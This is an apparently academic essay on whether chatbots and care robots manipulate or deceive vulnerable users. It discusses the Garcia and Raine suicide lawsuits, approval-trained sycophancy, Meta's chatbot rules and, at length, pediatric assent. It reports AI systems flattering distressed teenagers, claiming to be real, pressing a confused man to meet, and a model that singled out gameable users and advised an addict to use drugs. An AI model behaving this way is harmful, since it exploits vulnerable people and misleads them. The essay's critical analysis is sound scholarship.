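Philosophers disagree about whether robots like Paro deceive people in an objectionable way. In 2002 Robert Sparrow argued that old people benefit greatly from robot pets only if they are deluded about what the pets are, and that encouraging the delusion is wrong. In 2015 Andreas Matthias argued that deception by robots in health care can be permissible, and sometimes desirable, if it meets conditions concerning the patient's trust and autonomy. Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2021) hold that a robot can deceive someone without anybody intending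 it, and that such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society.

Sparrow's position seems too strict for the last stages of dementia, when a person may no longer care whether the seal is real and comfort is most of what anyone can offer. But the defense of kind falsehoods does not extend to Billie. The carer lies because the truth would cause anguish, and her lie keeps the woman safely at home. She also knows the woman, and her colleagues can question what she said. The truth would have only slightly disappointed Wongbandue, whereas Billie's falsehood led him to leave home at night.

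Kind lies should be monitored too, because staff can start telling them for their own convenience. The same 2023 paper on robots cites research on nursing homes where staff hide drugs in residents' food and drink. A robot that can tell white lies to calm a resident could also tell them to make him easier to manage, and a relative who visits once a week would have no way of knowing which purpose a lie served.

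### A vulnerable group or a vulnerable situation?

The case also raises the question of whom protective rules should cover. In Hendrix (2025), *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*, Robert Mahari of Stanford worries that lawmakers will focus on checking users' ages and leave adults with few safeguards. Ruchika Joshi of the Center for Democracy and Technology points out that people can become vulnerable through aging or a personal crisis.

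Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) develop this observation into a theory in *Situating Vulnerability*. They argue that lists of vulnerable groups can never be complete, treat a changing condition as a fixed trait, and stigmatize the people on them. They propose looking instead for vulnerable situations, which arise from a combination of the user's condition, the topic, how the relationship is developing, and the product's design. A recently bereaved lawyer talking to a chatbot at two in the morning may be in such a situation, while a healthy 80-year-old asking for a soup recipe is not.

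This describes Wongbandue fairly well. He had no diagnosis, so he might not have appeared on any list of impaired users, and proof of age would only have confirmed that he was an adult. But the conversation contained the signs. His messages were garbled, he mentioned a stroke, and he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real while the chatbot pushed for a meeting. Xu and colleagues propose that a system respond to such signs without trying to diagnose the user or permanently labeling him, and that it let him contest its judgment.

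They still give some weight to group membership. They think the most important risk to children may never show in any single chat, because thousands of pleasant conversations can teach a child what to expect of a relationship before she can question it. Being a minor should therefore raise the level of protection from the start. The European Union's ban on AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities also combines the two approaches, since it covers age and disability as well as a person's social or economic situation.

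Xu and colleagues concede that current systems do not reliably do what their proposal requires. Pedro's case also shows a risk in the proposal, since a system that can tell when a user is confused or desperate can use that information to take advantage of him. Rules for particular situations are therefore safest when added to a few rules that apply to everyone. For example, a chatbot can answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is real, even if it cannot recognize that the person has had a stroke. Repeating the answer would also help, since a person with a poor memory may ask again five minutes later.

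## Adolescents harmed after long chatbot use: whether manipulation needs intent

Probably no one at Meta wanted Thongbue Wongbandue to set out for New York. Similarly, parents in two American lawsuits claim that a chatbot drew their adolescent son into months of intimate conversation and contributed to his suicide, but nothing suggests that either company wanted the boys to die. People usually think of manipulation as intentional. If nobody meant to influence the boys in this way, it is unclear whether anyone manipulated them.

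### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died that February, aged 14, after using the app for about ten months. He talked mostly to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters, especially Daenerys Targaryen.

Garcia alleged that this character had a romantic and sexual relationship with Sewell while he withdrew from the rest of his life, and that in their last exchange it asked him to "come home". Her lawyers said the company had few if any means of protecting him or alerting an adult, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). They also said the chatbot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a partner and a psychotherapist.

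The company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead, though she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what the chatbot did to Sewell.

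A court is now unlikely to rule on Garcia's claims. Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, according to a filing of January 7, 2026 that Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court documents did not disclose the terms. In October 2026 Character.AI entered bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

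### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died in April 2025 at age 16, about seven months after he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. He had come to confide in it. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had systematically isolated him from the people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened.

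OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he started using it. The company also argues that he broke its terms of use, which require minors to have parental permission and forbid users to bypass its safeguards.

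Both sides' figures could be correct. A message that urges someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions may include some of the 100 times the chatbot directed Adam to seek help. It is hard to tell from these counts how the messages affected him, because that depends on what else the chatbot told him and in what order.

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* pleads, among other claims, negligence and strict product liability, which does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The family argues that ChatGPT was a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. But the family's lawyers said the amended complaint changed the allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. They claim that OpenAI deliberately weakened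 its rules on conversations about self-harm before releasing the model Adam used.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case with other suits over ChatGPT, and by December the coordinated group had 33. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another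 Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### How a chatbot comes to agree

Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells a chatbot that his family has given up on him. The chatbot has no information about his family except what he has typed, but it replies that he is right and that it understands him in a way they never have.

A chatbot can give this reply without anyone having written it or asked for it. In one common training method, people compare pairs of replies, or users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted scores. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, and that raters sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

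In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that held flattery in check. A company can therefore make a chatbot more flattering without intending to. The update cannot explain what ChatGPT told Adam Raine, because he died two weeks before it came out.

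Approval and engagement are different goals, since a user may give a reply a thumbs-up and log off, or spend whole evenings with a chatbot he would rate poorly. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a suit over another user's death, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o specifically to keep people engaged and that it "performed exactly as OpenAI intended". OpenAI has said that it does not measure success by time spent. Internal documents could show which account is closer to the truth, and the lawsuits may make some of them public.

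### Intent, recklessness and indifference

Many philosophers think manipulation requires intent. On Noggle's account, a manipulator deliberately moves a psychological lever away from its ideal setting, and someone who moves it by accident has only made a mistake. This seems right for ordinary cases. A friend who agrees too readily with an unhappy boy because she wants to be kind may harm him, but she is not manipulating him. On this view, nobody manipulated the sixteen-year-old either, because the engineers wanted good ratings and did not know about him.

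A defender of the view can add that the engineers may still be to blame for something else, such as negligence. That is fair, but it depends on describing their intention narrowly. If a company chooses a training method because flattered users come back, it intends to influence its users, including this boy, by flattering them. So even on the strictest view, a company that wanted the flattery could count as manipulating its users, but not one that got the flattery as an unwanted side effect.

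Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that a person can manipulate someone without intending to, if she aims to get them to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. In law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A chatbot company could meet this description if its staff knew that training on approval produces flattery, knew that some users are desperate, and released the model without adequate precautions. Researchers had published evidence by 2023 that training on approval produces flattery. The Raines and OpenAI disagree, roughly, about whether the precautions were adequate. On Baron's view, whether a company manipulated its users depends on what its staff knew and when, which outsiders can seldom find out without a lawsuit.

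Klenk's account requires less, because nobody has to be aware of a risk. In a 2021 paper that also rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden, he argues that manipulators are careless in that they want someone to do or believe something but do not care whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. This account fits training on approval well, because such training favors replies that users like, whether for being true or for being pleasant. The chatbot's reply to the boy came out of that process, and it offered no reasons to support the idea that his family had given up on him.

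The fit is imperfect, though, because a method that rewards approval is not wholly indifferent to reasons. People often prefer a reply because it contains good ones. Klenk's account also has the familiar trouble with small children. A lullaby shows a baby no reasons for sleeping, so a father who sings one seems to count as a manipulator. Klenk could reply that a baby has no reasons the father could show her, but then his account doesn't apply to babies. It works much better for a sixteen-year-old, who can respond to reasons. A chatbot could have asked a user that age what had happened that day.

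Others call the chatbot itself manipulative in a looser sense. Biologists say that some orchids deceive wasps, although orchids have no intentions, because the flowers evolved their shape by fooling wasps. Micah Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a system might count as having intent if it behaves as though it were pursuing an incentive to influence people. The models that learned to tell gameable users from others, and advised the recovering addict Pedro to take drugs, come close to this, closer than a model that flatters everybody alike. Engineers can use this looser sense to test for such behavior without first settling whether a machine has a mind, but it does not identify anyone to blame.

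Finally, one can assess how careful the chatbot's maker was. A company does something wrong if it trains a chatbot on users' approval, offers it to teenagers and never checks how it answers one in despair, whether or not the reply counts as manipulation. This is probably the most useful answer for courts, and product liability law already works in much this way. But carelessness also covers selling a toy with a sharp edge. Klenk's account adds what is specific to this case, which is that the product affects people by telling them what they like to hear. The two answers are compatible. The reply is manipulative because it was produced without regard for the boy's reasons, and how much the company is to blame depends on what it knew and what it did about it.

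### Meta's written rules

In August 2025 Horwitz reported for Reuters on a Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out which chatbot behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document allowed chatbots to engage a child "in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but it set limits, including a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

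Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

The document does not show that anyone at Meta wanted a chatbot to flirt with a child, because a company can permit a reply without intending it. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable replies.

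In the case of the sixteen-year-old, a company might plead that it never imagined such a conversation. Meta would find that much harder to say, because somebody there had imagined flirtation with a child, drafted a rule about it and sent the rule to colleagues for approval. On Baron's view, this establishes most of what recklessness requires, but it must still be shown that the people who approved the rule understood the danger to children. The permission also had practical effects, because raters who follow a rulebook that accepts flirting with minors have no ground for marking such replies down, so training does nothing to discourage them.

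Written rules can also be evidence of care. The Raines allege that in 2024 OpenAI told its model not to change the subject or end the conversation when a user talked about self-harm, where earlier guidance had called for a refusal. They present this as putting engagement before safety. It may also have been a sensible attempt not to abandon someone who had just confided in the chatbot, since an abrupt refusal can leave a desperate person feeling more alone. It would help to know what reasons the staff gave when they made the change, and whether they tested how the model behaved over weeks of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

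### Novels, games and chatbots

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people blamed its fictional hero for reported suicides among young men who had read the novel. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) asks why a chatbot company should bear more responsibility than Goethe did.

The philosopher Kendall Walton argued that readers of fiction play a game of make-believe, with the book as a prop. A reader can cry over a character without believing the character exists. Many adults seem to treat companion chatbots the same way. One woman compared hers to romance novels, which people read knowing they are untrue.

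Unlike a novel, a chatbot adapts to each user, who helps to write the story. It is available at any hour and has no chapters or last page to provide a natural stopping point. Goethe could not alter the copies already in people's hands or see how anyone was reading them, whereas a chatbot's developer can change it after release and see how people use it. Video games fall somewhere between novels and chatbots in these respects.

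Voinea and colleagues argue that chatbot companies bear more responsibility than novelists, even though users write half of the story. They hold that people who make things have a duty to avoid what a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm, if they can prevent it. A novelist can do little after publication. A game company can watch for harmful patterns among its players and change the rules. A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations, intervene during them, and change the product for everyone. When Replika's chatbots were sexually harassing users, for example, the company reduced their capacity for erotic role-play.

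Companies also make the fiction "leaky", as the paper puts it. The chatbot draws on earlier conversations, refers to events in the user's life and appears in a window that looks like any messaging app. This makes it harder for users to keep the story apart from their own lives, and children and teenagers are among those most likely to confuse the two, according to the paper. A request to "come home", ordinary in a fantasy romance, is dangerous when made to a boy who has been talking about suicide. A human author playing the part would probably have dropped the role at that point.

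On this argument, a company can be responsible even if nobody intended harm and nobody could predict a particular reply. It has to take reasonable steps against the kinds of harm it can foresee, though it need not prevent every bad outcome. If grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts, the company may have to withdraw the product, according to the paper. Character.AI took a partial step in this direction in November 2025, when it stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

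The argument is strongest where a company is already monitoring. If the Raines are right that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, the company could hardly say it had no way to notice. The argument is weaker for companies that choose not to look, because they could claim to have foreseen less. Voinea and colleagues answer that some risks are foreseeable from the design alone, which seems right for a companion that talks to teenagers about love. They say less about privacy. A teenager may confide in a chatbot because he thinks nobody is reading, and a company that monitors him for his own safety also learns a great deal about him.

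### What would have happened otherwise

OpenAI's main defense is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. He had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and nobody can know how his last seven months would have gone without it. He might have died anyway, or even sooner if some of its advice to seek help did him good. Suicide usually has several causes, and unhappy teenagers may use chatbots more because they are unhappy. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people would die by suicide after using ChatGPT even if it had no effect on anyone.

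This is a good objection to treating the two lawsuits as proof that chatbots cause suicide, but a weaker one to holding companies responsible for their conduct. The duty that Voinea and colleagues describe concerns what a prudent person could foresee, and a company can breach it without anyone coming to harm. A lifeguard who spends the afternoon on his phone has neglected his duty even if nobody drowns, or if the one swimmer who drowns could not have been saved. The estimate of a million users a week also counts against the company in one way, since it shows how many despairing people the company should expect to use its chatbot.

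Whether the reply to the sixteen-year-old was manipulative likewise depends on what it said and how it came about, not on what he did the next day. The danger he was already in is no defense either. People known to be vulnerable need more care, and courts have long held that someone who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person cannot use that fragility to escape liability.

None of this shows that a company is responsible for a death. To establish that, the families have to persuade a court that ChatGPT probably contributed, which will depend on the full transcripts and how experts interpret them. Research on whole populations could help answer the general question of whether chatbots contribute to such deaths. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers reported a suicide on the front page, although he could not identify which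 deaths the coverage had caused. A similar study of chatbots might compare deaths or hospital visits before and after a company changes its model, but the companies hold most of the usage data.

### Why adolescents are hard to place

These cases are hard to judge because teenagers' mental abilities mature at different ages. The 11-country project found that self-regulation is still improving into the twenties. Grace Icenogle and colleagues reported from the same project in 2019 that the ability to reason in calm conditions reaches adult levels at about 16, years earlier than self-restraint does. A 16-year-old may therefore reason as well as his teacher about a school assignment, but much worse about his own life late at night after a quarrel. These ages are averages, and some 14-year-olds manage their feelings better than some 30-year-olds.

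A teenager's ability to reason well can also help a chatbot draw them in. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, used ChatGPT to discuss faith and philosophy. His father's lawsuit alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a mentor and introduced dark existential ideas to deepen his engagement. If the allegation is true, the chatbot reached him through his ability to follow a philosophical conversation, which a younger child would not have had.

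An accommodating chatbot can seem respectful to teenagers, who often complain that adults do not take their views seriously. Accepting an adult's account of his own life is usually a way of respecting him. But a teenager's despair may be a poor guide to what he will think in a month, or even the next morning, and suicidal crises often pass. On Noggle's view of childhood, somebody has to speak for the person he will become. A chatbot that agrees with him appears to offer a second opinion supporting his present mood, though its response is based only on what he told it.

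This suggests that the chatbot should sometimes disagree with him and, above all, should not try to replace his family. This doesn't mean it should treat him like a six-year-old or report everything he says to his parents. Some teenagers have good reason to keep things from their parents, such as a gay boy whose father would throw him out if he knew. If every sad message alerted their parents, many teenagers would stop telling chatbots about their troubles, and some of them would tell nobody. Several legislatures have passed laws since these deaths, and they have had to decide how far a company should protect an adolescent from himself and how much privacy it should allow him.

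## A child who refuses medicine: how pediatric assent works

Pediatricians have long treated patients who are too young to consent. In *Autonomy, Beneficence, and the Rights of Parents and Children*, a teaching guide from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), Cummings and Mercurio describe an eight-year-old boy who is disruptive at home and in class, perhaps because of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). His parents demand psychotropic drugs, which act on the mind. The boy sits alone on the examination table, repeating "I don't want to take anything". The guide leaves trainee doctors to work out an answer.

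The boy cannot legally consent, so his parents decide for him, within limits. Cummings and Mercurio give several reasons for this authority: parents have to raise the child, they usually know him best and love him, and they have to live with the results. But authority over a child is not a form of autonomy, since it concerns someone else's life. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995) similarly criticizes the phrase "proxy consent", because a person who consents expresses her own beliefs and values, which nobody else can do for her. Parents therefore give permission, and the child gives assent where possible.

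Even adults, who have a right to refuse treatment, do not necessarily have a right to demand it, so the parents cannot simply demand a drug. Navin and Wasserman, in *Reasons to Amplify the Role of Parental Permission in Pediatric Treatment*, describe later AAP documents as more favorable to parents because the documents suggest that pediatricians may override parents' requests only above some threshold of harm. Still, a doctor who has not yet established whether the boy has ADHD has an ordinary medical reason to wait.

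### The four parts of assent

The pediatrician William Bartholome wrote the first draft of the AAP's statement in 1985, and the Academy published it ten years later. One of its examples is medication for an attention-deficit disorder in a third grader, a child of eight or nine. In such a case the American Academy of Pediatrics encourages doctors to seek the child's assent as well as the parents' permission. Assent has at least four parts:

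- helping the child understand his condition, as far as his age allows
- telling him what to expect from tests and treatment
- checking how well he understands, and what is influencing his response, including any inappropriate pressure to accept
- asking whether he is willing to go ahead

The AAP updated its guidance in 2016 and kept these four parts.

The name of the disorder will mean little to the boy. The doctor could ask him what happens at school when he has to sit still, and explain that some children find this much harder than others and that this doesn't make them bad. She should also admit that she doesn't yet know whether this is his problem. He has probably heard a lot about his behavior from adults, most of it unfriendly, and may think the medicine is a punishment.

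He also needs to know what the treatment would be like. Stimulants, the usual drugs for ADHD, often reduce a child's appetite and can make it hard to fall asleep. An eight-year-old will notice both, and will trust the doctor less if she did not mention them. He may also want to know whether his classmates will find out. Ilina Singh interviewed about 150 children in Britain and the United States for a study published in 2012. Many of those on ADHD drugs thought the drugs helped them, but reported little real conversation with their doctors about the treatment.

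The doctor could check his understanding by asking what he thinks the medicine is for and why he doesn't want it. He may be afraid of choking on a tablet, in which case she can prescribe a liquid. Or he may understand what the medicine is for and dislike the idea of a drug that changes how he feels. She should also notice that his parents are demanding the drug while he sits by himself, and perhaps talk to him for a few minutes without them. The AAP mentions only pressure to accept treatment, but a child can also be under pressure to refuse, for example from an older brother who says the pills are for crazy people.

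The last part of assent is asking the child to agree to the treatment. The American Academy of Pediatrics holds that no one should ask for a patient's views without intending to weigh them seriously. If the child must have the treatment whatever he says, the doctor should tell him so and not deceive him. So the doctor shouldn't ask "Shall we try some medicine?" if the adults have already decided. The doctor can still offer real choices, such as whether the child takes it with water or yogurt.

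### What to do about his refusal

A child's persistent refusal counts most in research that cannot benefit him directly. According to the AAP, it should also carry considerable weight when a treatment isn't essential or can safely wait. Doctors should respect a patient who temporarily refuses so that he can understand more or come to terms with his fears, and should use coercion only as a last resort.

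Under these rules, the doctor should not prescribe medicine for the boy at this visit. Nobody has confirmed the diagnosis, ADHD is rarely an emergency, and behavioral treatment is another option. In a trial published in 2016 by William Pelham and colleagues, children with ADHD who began with behavioral treatment broke fewer classroom rules than those who began with a drug. The doctor could arrange an assessment and help for the parents and the teacher, then discuss medicine again in a couple of months.

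Suppose by then the boy has the diagnosis, is falling badly behind at school, and still says no. His parents may give permission, and the AAP accepts that treatment can sometimes proceed over a child's objection, though it warns that this may damage his relationships with the adults. Forcing a tablet on an eight-year-old every morning would also make everyone miserable. Because most stimulants wear off within a day, the doctor could propose a two-week trial and promise to stop if he hates it. This is much better than vaguely assuring him that he will get used to it, provided she and his parents would really stop.

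The answer depends on the illness. A doctor who suspects meningitis cannot wait two months for a child to agree, but she can explain what she is doing while she does it.

### Silence, refusal and legal competence

Some children in the boy's position would swallow the tablet without a word. In American research on children, that would not count as assent. eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions*, part of the federal rules on such research, defines assent as a child's affirmative agreement, not a mere failure to object. Teachers College, Columbia University's *assent in research* says a child must actively show willingness, not just comply with directions. It advises researchers who work with preschoolers to observe how a child normally behaves and to pay attention to her nonverbal behavior as well as her answers.

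The rule exists because children spend much of their day doing what adults tell them, so their compliance is weak evidence of what they want. Research on people with dementia has a companion rule that any sign of resistance is normally enough reason to stop. Together the rules make it hard to enroll someone who cannot consent and easy for that person to leave. An American ethics board can waive a child's assent if a study offers an important health benefit that is available only in research. Neither rule applies to ordinary treatment, where the law usually requires only the parents' permission. But a doctor who takes assent seriously has the same reason not to treat the boy's silence as a yes.

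English law lets some children under 16 consent to treatment themselves, rather than only assent to it. In the early 1980s Victoria Gillick, a mother of several daughters, challenged government advice that doctors could in some cases prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. She lost in the House of Lords in 1985. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the treatment involves. Lawyers call such a child "Gillick competent". Like other tests of capacity, this one depends on the decision, so a girl of 13 might be competent to have a broken wrist set but not to choose between two kinds of heart surgery. An eight-year-old is very unlikely to be competent to decide about a drug he might take for years.

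Gillick competence gives a child more power to accept treatment than to refuse it. In 1992 the Court of Appeal decided that a court could order treatment for a 16-year-old girl with anorexia against her wishes, whether or not she was competent. Critics think this makes no sense, because a child who understands a treatment well enough to accept it must also understand it well enough to refuse it. The judges' position is easier to understand given that a doctor has already recommended the treatment, so refusing it is usually riskier than accepting it. On that reasoning, the risk justifies overriding her, and a court would insult her by pretending that she does not understand.

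Many American states let minors consent to treatment for sexually transmitted diseases or drug abuse, and some let "mature minors" consent to treatment more generally. The AAP's 1995 statement also cites a small experiment from 1982, in which Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 imaginary medical decisions. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The nine-year-olds understood and reasoned less well, but mostly made sensible choices. Assent is designed for roughly this situation, where a child can't be left to decide but still has something worth hearing.

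### Why a child's agreement matters

Pediatricians and philosophers give several reasons to ask for the boy's assent even when his parents can overrule him, and those reasons support different practices.

One reason to seek a child's assent is that the child is becoming autonomous and deserves respect for it. The AAP's 2016 guidance refers to "fundamental respect for other persons by virtue of their personal autonomy", in a passage Crist quoted for Reuters Health in 2019. This reason fits a 15-year-old better than a four-year-old. Like many definitions of manipulation, it has the weakness of relying on an ability the child has only in part.

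Another answer is that assent is good for children. A child who knows what is coming may be less frightened, trust the doctor more and cooperate better. The AAP says only that involving children in discussions may build trust and "perhaps improve long-term health outcomes". But if these benefits were the only reason to seek assent, doctors could stop asking any child who did better without being asked.

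Seeking a child's assent may also train the child to make medical decisions. The AAP wants children gradually to take over responsibility for their own health, and Noggle and Schapiro would presumably approve, since both think adults should help children become people who can govern themselves. But training can't be the only reason to seek assent. A seven-year-old who is dying of leukemia and does not want another blood test will never use the training, yet her wishes matter no less than those of a child who will recover.

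Navin and Wasserman (2019), in *Capacity for Preferences and Pediatric Assent Implications for Pediatric Practice*, offer a justification that applies to her. They argue that simply having preferences about treatment gives children a claim to have their assent sought. Respecting a preference has value that doesn't depend on the patient's autonomy or best interests, so a child can have this claim even if she reasons badly and would be no better off for getting her way. The claim can be outweighed, and Wasserman told Crist that doctors are sometimes morally obligated to treat children over their objections.

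This seems the best account of why the dying girl's wishes matter, and it also applies to adults with dementia. But how a preference arose must matter too, because others can create one. A robot, for example, could make a child want to stay by saying it will be lonely if the child leaves. If every preference counted equally, an adult could get around assent by first making the child want the treatment. The AAP's check for inappropriate pressure is therefore essential even on this view, and perhaps should cover tricks too.

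The matter remains unsettled. *Pediatric assent in clinical practice* (Wasserman, Najor and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 articles on assent to treatment, published from 2010 to 2020 and found by searching 11 databases. The review found wide agreement that assent is morally valuable, but what counted as valid assent varied with the treatment, the child's age and the culture. Writers used the word for two different long-term processes: finding out what a child wants over the course of an illness, and helping her mature. Their reasons for seeking assent were often unclear. Navin is also an author of the review, so two of its authors have a theory of their own to promote, but their finding matches the variety of answers above.

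### Is assent incoherent?

In 2011 the British pediatrician Paul Baines argued in an article that assent to research is "incoherent and wrong". On this view, if a child understands enough to decide, the doctor should seek her consent. The agreement of a child who doesn't understand enough cannot authorize anything, so asking for it is a formality that may mislead her about who makes the decision.

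The parents' permission already authorizes treatment. Asking for the boy's agreement has other uses, so the dilemma is not decisive. The doctor may learn by talking to him that he is afraid of tablets, and his refusal is a reason to try the behavioral treatment first. Judges in custody cases likewise listen to children without letting them choose where to live, and few people think this is incoherent.

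The objection applies more strongly to the way some institutions practice assent. Giving a seven-year-old a simpler copy of her parents' form to sign suggests that her signature serves the same purpose as theirs. The AAP warned against "assent forms" in 1995 for the related reason that paperwork cannot replace a conversation.

### Asking when the adults have already decided

The AAP holds that doctors should ask for assent only when they would respect a refusal. Bartholome, whose draft had started the process, objected in an angry letter to the journal that had published the statement. He thought doctors should always ask, and should apologize whenever they treat a child over his objections, even if the child needs the treatment. Navin and Wasserman (2019), in *Pediatric Assent and Treating Children Over Objection*, agree with him.

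They illustrate the idea with a four-year-old who needs a doctor to remove an abscess. When he sees the needle for the anesthetic, he cries and thrashes. The doctor explains why he needs the shot and how it will help, then says "Sorry, buddy" just before giving it. Crist reports that they mean the apology to acknowledge that the child has experienced the treatment as a harm, not to admit guilt. Robert Macauley, who then chaired the AAP's bioethics committee, replied that the two positions are close, but that "a choice is only a choice if it's really a choice".

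Macauley is right to object to the question "Do you want the shot?", since a child who says no and gets it anyway learns that his answer didn't matter. But a doctor can find out what a child wants without implying that he can refuse. She might say, "I know you don't want this, and I have to do it anyway. What's the worst part?" If he says it is seeing the needle, she can cover it. The apology means most when the doctor has also changed whatever she could. If she said "Sorry, buddy" in the same cheerful tone to every child, it would soon mean very little.

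### Distraction, stickers, bribes and hidden medicine

The AAP's warning against inappropriate pressure implies that some influence is appropriate. Parents and nurses often use such influence, and some common methods fit with assent better than others.

Distraction is usually harmless, as when a nurse has a child blow bubbles during an injection. In a 2018 Cochrane review of 59 trials of psychological methods for needle pain, Kathryn Birnie and colleagues found that distraction helps, although much of the evidence was of low quality. Distraction does not depend on the child's ignorance, since a child who knows what the bubbles are for can still enjoy them. But it would be deceptive to start a cartoon and inject a child while she watches, without having told her about the injection, and she might reasonably distrust such distractions afterward.

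A sticker at the end of a visit is a kindness. If the nurse promises it beforehand, it becomes an incentive, but one too small to overcome a serious objection. Rewards are also an ordinary part of behavioral treatment for ADHD, so the boy may get a sticker chart whether or not he takes a drug.

Parents often call a larger reward a "bribe". Suppose the boy's mother promises to take him swimming on Saturday if he takes his tablets all week. She conceals nothing and leaves him free to refuse. It would be different if she threatened to keep him from his friends until he gave in. But the promise gives him a reason to take the tablets that has nothing to do with his health, and if he badly wants to go swimming, he may not mention that they make him feel sick. A reward is therefore better for overcoming reluctance, such as dislike of the taste, than for overcoming an objection that nobody has asked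 him about.

Some psychologists also worry that rewarding children for an activity can make them less interested in it. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found that preschoolers who had drawn pictures for a promised certificate later spent less time drawing by choice. This concern matters less for medicine because children rarely take it for enjoyment.

Hiding the medicine in his pudding is the hardest method to defend. The boy cannot object to a drug he doesn't know he is taking, or tell anyone that it makes him feel odd. If he finds out, he may stop trusting his mother and the food she gives him. Stirring the drug into jam in front of him, to improve the taste, has none of these drawbacks. Hiding an antibiotic in a one-year-old's food is much less troubling, because she could not follow an explanation anyway. Hiding grated carrot in a pasta sauce is less troubling too,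 because carrot, unlike the boy's drug, doesn't affect a child's mind.

*Children and the Limits of Paternalism* (Carey, 2017) argues that adults can wrong children by treating them as children, contrary to what philosophers sometimes assume. It distinguishes compensatory from non-compensatory paternalism and argues that the non-compensatory kind is much harder to justify and sometimes wrong. One could apply this to the boy by asking whether an adult is making up for something he cannot yet do, such as giving enough weight to next year at school. The promise of swimming arguably does this. The pudding also prevents him from doing something he can do, which is to say what he thinks of the drug.

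### The same bribe from a parent and from a stranger

If a stranger in the waiting room promised the boy the same swimming trip for a week of tablets, most parents would be appalled, even if the man meant well and the drug was the right one. Yet the reward is the same, and the boy understands it just as well. The difference between the two offers is hard to explain if we define manipulation only by how an influence affects someone's reasoning, whether by bypassing, tricking or pressuring it.

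Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, uses their relationships to the child to explain why a mother may overrule her when a stranger may not. He thinks paternalism means treating someone as if you were their parent. It covers any attempt to influence a person's choice because you fear she will otherwise choose badly for herself, including welcome offers such as dessert for finishing the vegetables. It is wrong when you do not stand in the right relationship to her. He contrasts this with Schapiro's view that adults may overrule children because a child's will is not yet her own. If that were the basic reason, it would apply to the stranger as much as to the mother, and Schapiro would need a further principle to explain why the stranger may not overrule the child.

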